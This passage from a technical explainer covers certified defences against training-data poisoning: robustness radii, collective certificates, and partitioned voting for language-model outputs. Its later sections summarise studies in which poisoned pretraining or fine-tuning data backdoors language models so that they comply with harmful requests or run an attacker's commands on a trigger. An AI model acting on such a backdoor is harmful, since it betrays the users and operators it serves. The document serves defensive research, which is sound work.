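Most experiments compute radii on clean benchmark data and consider what an attacker could do to it. A defender who has collected data from the web has a harder problem, because any attack has already happened. Let D be the collected dataset and C the clean dataset the defender would have had without the attack. The defender wants to know what a classifier trained on C would have predicted, but can only train on D and compute a radius from D.

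This is enough if the distance between datasets is symmetric, meaning that it takes as many changes to get from C to D as from D to C. Suppose the radius at D is r and the attacker made at most r changes. Then

d(C, D) ≤ r, so d(D, C) ≤ r, so C is in P_r(D), so f_x(C) = f_x(D).

Undoing the attack takes at most r changes, so the radius at D covers the clean dataset. The prediction is therefore the same as it would have been with the clean data, even though the defender never sees that data.

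The argument works for label flips, the symmetric difference that Levine and Feizi use, and the bagging distance. With bagging, drawing the random samples after collecting the data also helps the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison without knowing the draws.

Suppose a defender trains a majority-label classifier on 60 spam and 40 legitimate emails, and an attacker can flip labels. The radius is 9. If the attacker has already flipped at most nine labels, the clean set had at least 51 spam emails, so a classifier trained on it would also have predicted "spam". The prediction would also survive up to nine further flips, because the resulting datasets are still within nine flips of the defender's.

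The argument fails if the attacker made more changes than the radius allows, and the defender cannot tell from the radius whether this has happened. Suppose the clean set had 60 spam and 40 legitimate emails, and the attacker relabeled 25 of the spam emails as legitimate, leaving 35 labeled spam and 65 labeled legitimate. The classifier then wrongly predicts "legitimate" with a radius of 15, which is larger than the radius of the correct prediction on the clean set.

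This deception takes many flips, however. If the attacker flips the labels one at a time, the first nine flips can't change the prediction, because the clean set has a radius of 9. Once the dataset is within 15 flips of the final one, the prediction must already be "legitimate". The attack therefore needs at least 9 + 15 + 1 = 25 flips, whereas ten would be enough to produce the same false prediction with a radius of 0.

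If the attacker can only insert examples, the distance is no longer symmetric, and the defender needs a certificate against deletions. The dataset in hand, D, is then C plus at most r inserted examples, so deleting those examples gives back C. If no deletion of up to r examples from D can change the prediction, then f_x(C) = f_x(D). A certificate against insertions does not guarantee this, because it covers only D and larger datasets, and C is smaller.

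Using the wrong radius can badly mislead a defender. Suppose a spam filter returns "legitimate" if its training set contains any email from the same sender labeled legitimate, and "spam" otherwise. An attacker inserts the only such email before the defender collects the data. No further insertion can change the prediction, so the radius against insertions is infinite. But deleting the attacker's email changes the prediction to "spam", so the radius against deletions is 0, which correctly shows that a single inserted email could have decided the outcome.

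By the same reasoning, a defender who suspects past deletions needs a certificate against insertions. If the attacker could insert or modify examples, the defender needs a certificate against deletions and modifications. If the attacker could only modify examples, or could insert, delete and modify them, the certificate must cover the same operations as the attack.

The radius can also be larger for past attacks than for future ones. In the earlier bagging example, the formulas certified 243 insertions or 414 deletions. A defender can then prove that 400 past insertions did not change the prediction, but can't rule out that 400 future ones would.

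### One poisoned dataset for all inputs

Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A collective certificate instead bounds how many predictions in a test set a single poisoned training set can change.

Suppose three models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote on three spam emails.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ensemble |
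|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | spam | spam | legitimate | spam |
| Email 2 | legitimate | spam | spam | spam |
| Email 3 | spam | legitimate | spam | spam |

An attacker who inserts one training example can corrupt one model. The vote on each email is 2–1, so losing one spam vote would change its label. All three radii are therefore 0, and the certified accuracy at a budget of 1 is also 0.

However, the attacker can't change all three labels at once. Corrupting model A changes the labels of emails 1 and 3, but A already votes "legitimate" on email 2, so that label stays the same. Corrupting B leaves email 3's label unchanged, and corrupting C leaves email 1's unchanged. Any single insertion therefore leaves at least one of the three predictions intact, though which one depends on the attacker. This is useful to an operator who wants to limit the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't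 guarantee the label of any particular email.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes this limit for larger ensembles with an integer program. Each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker has reached that model and 0 otherwise. The attacker's budget limits how many variables can be 1, and the program finds the choice that changes the most predictions. If the models train on overlapping random samples, the program instead needs a variable for every training example, which makes it much larger.

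The problem is NP-hard, so large test sets are divided into groups of inputs, each group is solved separately, and the results are added up. The total is still a valid upper limit because this method allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each group. With one input per group, it is the same as the ordinary calculation.

In one experiment, 20 models trained on 35,211 bank records predicted the labels of 10,000 others. Certifying each prediction separately showed that one insertion or deletion in the training data could change at most 401 predictions. The collective certificate lowered that limit to 282. For five insertions or deletions, it lowered the limit only from 5,314 to 5,070. A larger budget gives the attacker so many combinations of changes to choose from that at least one changes nearly every prediction that can be changed at all.

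The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 when the budget was high. With 50 models and a budget equal to a quarter of that number, certified accuracy rose from 38.8% to 43.4%. Dividing the test images into groups helped here, because the solver ran out of time on the full problem and could prove a certified accuracy of only 40.1%.

A collective certificate can also cover an attack that has already happened. If an attacker had already inserted or deleted one record in the bank dataset, at most 282 of the 10,000 predictions would differ from those from training on the clean data.

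### Guarantees for generated text

A classifier chooses from a few labels, and a defender usually wants to prevent any change to the predicted label. Most changes to a language model's answer, which it writes one token at a time from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, are harmless. In Ghitu and Wicker's example of cleaning advice, it makes no difference whether the answer begins with "You" or "To", but it matters a great deal if the answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

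A guarantee for generated text can take two forms. An answer is stable if no permitted poisoning can change any of its tokens, and valid if no permitted poisoning can produce an output from a list of harmful ones. Both guarantees come from dividing the training data into parts, training one model on each part, and having the models vote on each token.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 9 votes, "I" gets 8, "Unfortunately" gets 3 and "Sure" gets none. Moving one vote from "Sorry" to "I" changes the first word, so the stability radius is 0. But a reply that starts with "I" may be just as safe. The defender worries more about "Sure", which would suggest that the model is about to comply.

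Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the smallest attack that makes a chosen token win. The attacker takes votes from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on. Every vote taken goes to the chosen token.

| Votes moved | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
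| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If "Sure" loses ties, it needs seven votes to win, so the validity radius is 6. The paper's printed formula gives the vote count at which the target catches up with the others. This equals the number of votes moved only if the target starts with none, as it does here. Otherwise the defender has to subtract the target's starting votes, or the radius will be too large.

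In a longer output, each token depends on the ones before it, so the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. Changing any token changes the answer, so the answer is only as stable as its least stable token. To produce a particular harmful sentence, however, an attacker has to win the vote on every token, so one token with a large validity radius is enough to block that exact sentence. Ghitu and Wicker nevertheless use the smallest validity radius along the sentence as its radius, which is safe but more cautious than necessary.

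To save time, the models can vote on whole phrases. This takes fewer rounds, but models that word the same answer differently split their votes.

In tests with 20 models trained on preference data, validity (the first token cannot become that of a given unsafe answer) was much easier to certify than stability (the first token cannot change at all). At a budget of 5, stability was certified for 45 to 70% of prompts, depending on the language model, and validity for 96 to 99%. At a budget of 9, the share of prompts with certified validity fell to between 26 and 55%.

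A collective certificate, which makes the attacker use one poisoned dataset against 100 prompts at once, raised it again to between 93 and 99%. As with the three emails, this guarantees how many answers survive but not which ones. (The optimisation problem as printed counts the prompts that the attacker changes, while the accompanying theorem treats the result as the share that survives.)

The largest radii came from a model that chooses which software tool to use for a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and counted every other valid tool call as harmful. The resulting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this training. The median validity radius was 249 by their convention, so 248 insertions or deletions (about 0.5% of the dataset) or 124 modifications are safe.

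The main drawback is that the system answers requests slowly. One model took 0.3 seconds, but running all 500 in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would reduce the time but require far more hardware. Another version trained only the last three layers of each model, so that all 500 could share the rest. It was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 162.

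All 500 models also began as copies of the same pretrained language model, and the certificate does not cover that model's original training data. A backdoor planted in that data could affect every vote.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

The tool-choosing ensemble can withstand 248 poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data, from which a pretrained model learns a specific task. The certificate does not cover the earlier pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents backdoored every model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

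For the largest model in that study, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attack with 100 documents did not work. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Later work suggests that some backdoors do survive. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens and then completed the training with clean data. When a request contained the more effective of two kinds of trigger, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts. With the other kind, the figure was about 11%. The attack still had some effect when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens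 in the earlier study's 250 documents.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies more in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 were enough to make models comply with harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), which tested hidden backdoors in models that use software tools, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The required number evidently depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, so no single figure works as a budget for every system.

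Partitioning could certify predictions against some of these attack sizes, but not all. Certifying against 50 insertions requires at least 100 parts, even if the vote is unanimous. With 100 parts, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would provide 100 examples per model, as in the tool-choosing experiment, but a set of 1,000 would provide only ten.

Certifying a pretrained model against 250 inserted documents would require splitting the training data into at least 500 parts. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens this way would leave about 520 million tokens in each part, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in the study was trained on. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to generate each token of an answer.

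These attack experiments also suggest the certificates are very pessimistic. If 100 documents are too few to backdoor a language model, a single document is unlikely to control one, yet the proof assumes it can. To win a majority, an attacker might need to put more than 100 documents into each of 251 parts, or over 25,000 in total. Nobody has proved this, and a better attack might need far fewer.

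For image data, money may be a more realistic limit on an attacker than effort. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. Levine and Feizi's median radius on CIFAR-10 is nine images, which is larger than this attack as a percentage of the dataset (0.02%) but far smaller as a count, since 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. The percentage is the right comparison only if the radius grows in proportion to the dataset.

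All these budgets assume an attacker outside the organisation. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder could poison most or all of the data. A radius gives no protection in that case, because the guarantee holds only if someone trustworthy runs the training procedure.

### Choosing a budget

To draw any conclusion from a radius, the defender needs an upper limit on how much an attacker could have changed. The defender has to base this limit on how the data were collected, including who could add, edit or remove examples, how many each person could affect, and whether one person could pose as several. The dataset alone isn't enough, because poisoned examples may look like ordinary ones.

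Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 50,000 emails. Staff supplied 30,000 on a closed system, and members of the public submitted the other 20,000, with a limit of 20 per account. If the company believes that an attacker could control at most ten accounts, it must allow for up to 200 inserted emails. Any such emails are already in the dataset, so the company needs a certificate against 200 deletions. It can also restrict the deletions to the public emails, which may give a larger radius.

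The company could also split the emails by account instead of by content. All emails from one account would then go to the same model, so an attacker with ten accounts could affect at most ten models, however many emails each account submitted. This measures the radius in accounts, which may be easier to limit than emails. For data from the web, the domain might be the natural unit, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace everything on it.

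These estimates are only as reliable as the limit on accounts or domains. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that often no such limit exists, because attackers can keep posting material or pretend to be many users. They propose instead measuring an attack by its duration, the time between the first and last poisoned examples, and its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began. The attacker may change any number of examples during the attack.

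Their defence trains a new model on recent data in each period, such as each month, and the latest models vote. Suppose each of 20 models learned from a different month's data, and they vote 16 to 4. An attack lasting five months can affect at most five models, so at worst the winner still leads 11 to 9 and the prediction is safe. In the archive of news headlines that Wang and Feizi use for testing, five months would be about 13,500 headlines. If each model learned from two months of data, a five-month attack could affect six models and produce a tie, so the guarantee would cover only four months.

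A radius measured in time requires dates that the attacker can't falsify, such as when the defender first collected each example. It also offers little protection against someone who has been poisoning the data slowly for years. But a defender who knows when a source opened to the public, or when an account was hacked, may find a limit on time easier to justify than a limit on the number of poisoned examples.

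ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* observes that most certificates assume an attacker who alters a stored dataset once, before training. But if a system keeps learning after release, an attacker who can watch it learn may adapt each new example to the model's current state. If the defender retrains from scratch on all the stored data, the guarantee still holds against this attacker, because it covers every dataset within the budget. However, the defender has to count all the poison accumulated since collection began and compute a new radius after each retraining.

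If each new example instead updates the existing model, the result depends on the order in which examples arrive, and a radius computed for a fixed dataset no longer applies. ServiceNow's researchers developed a certificate for this setting, but it limits the average loss and does not guarantee individual predictions.

Once the defender has chosen a budget, they can use the radius to help decide which predictions to check. Ghitu and Wicker imagine an assistant that prepares a bank transfer and marks each part of the instruction with its radius. If the recipient's name is safe against 250 changes to the training data but the amount is safe against only three, an employee can check the amount before sending the money.
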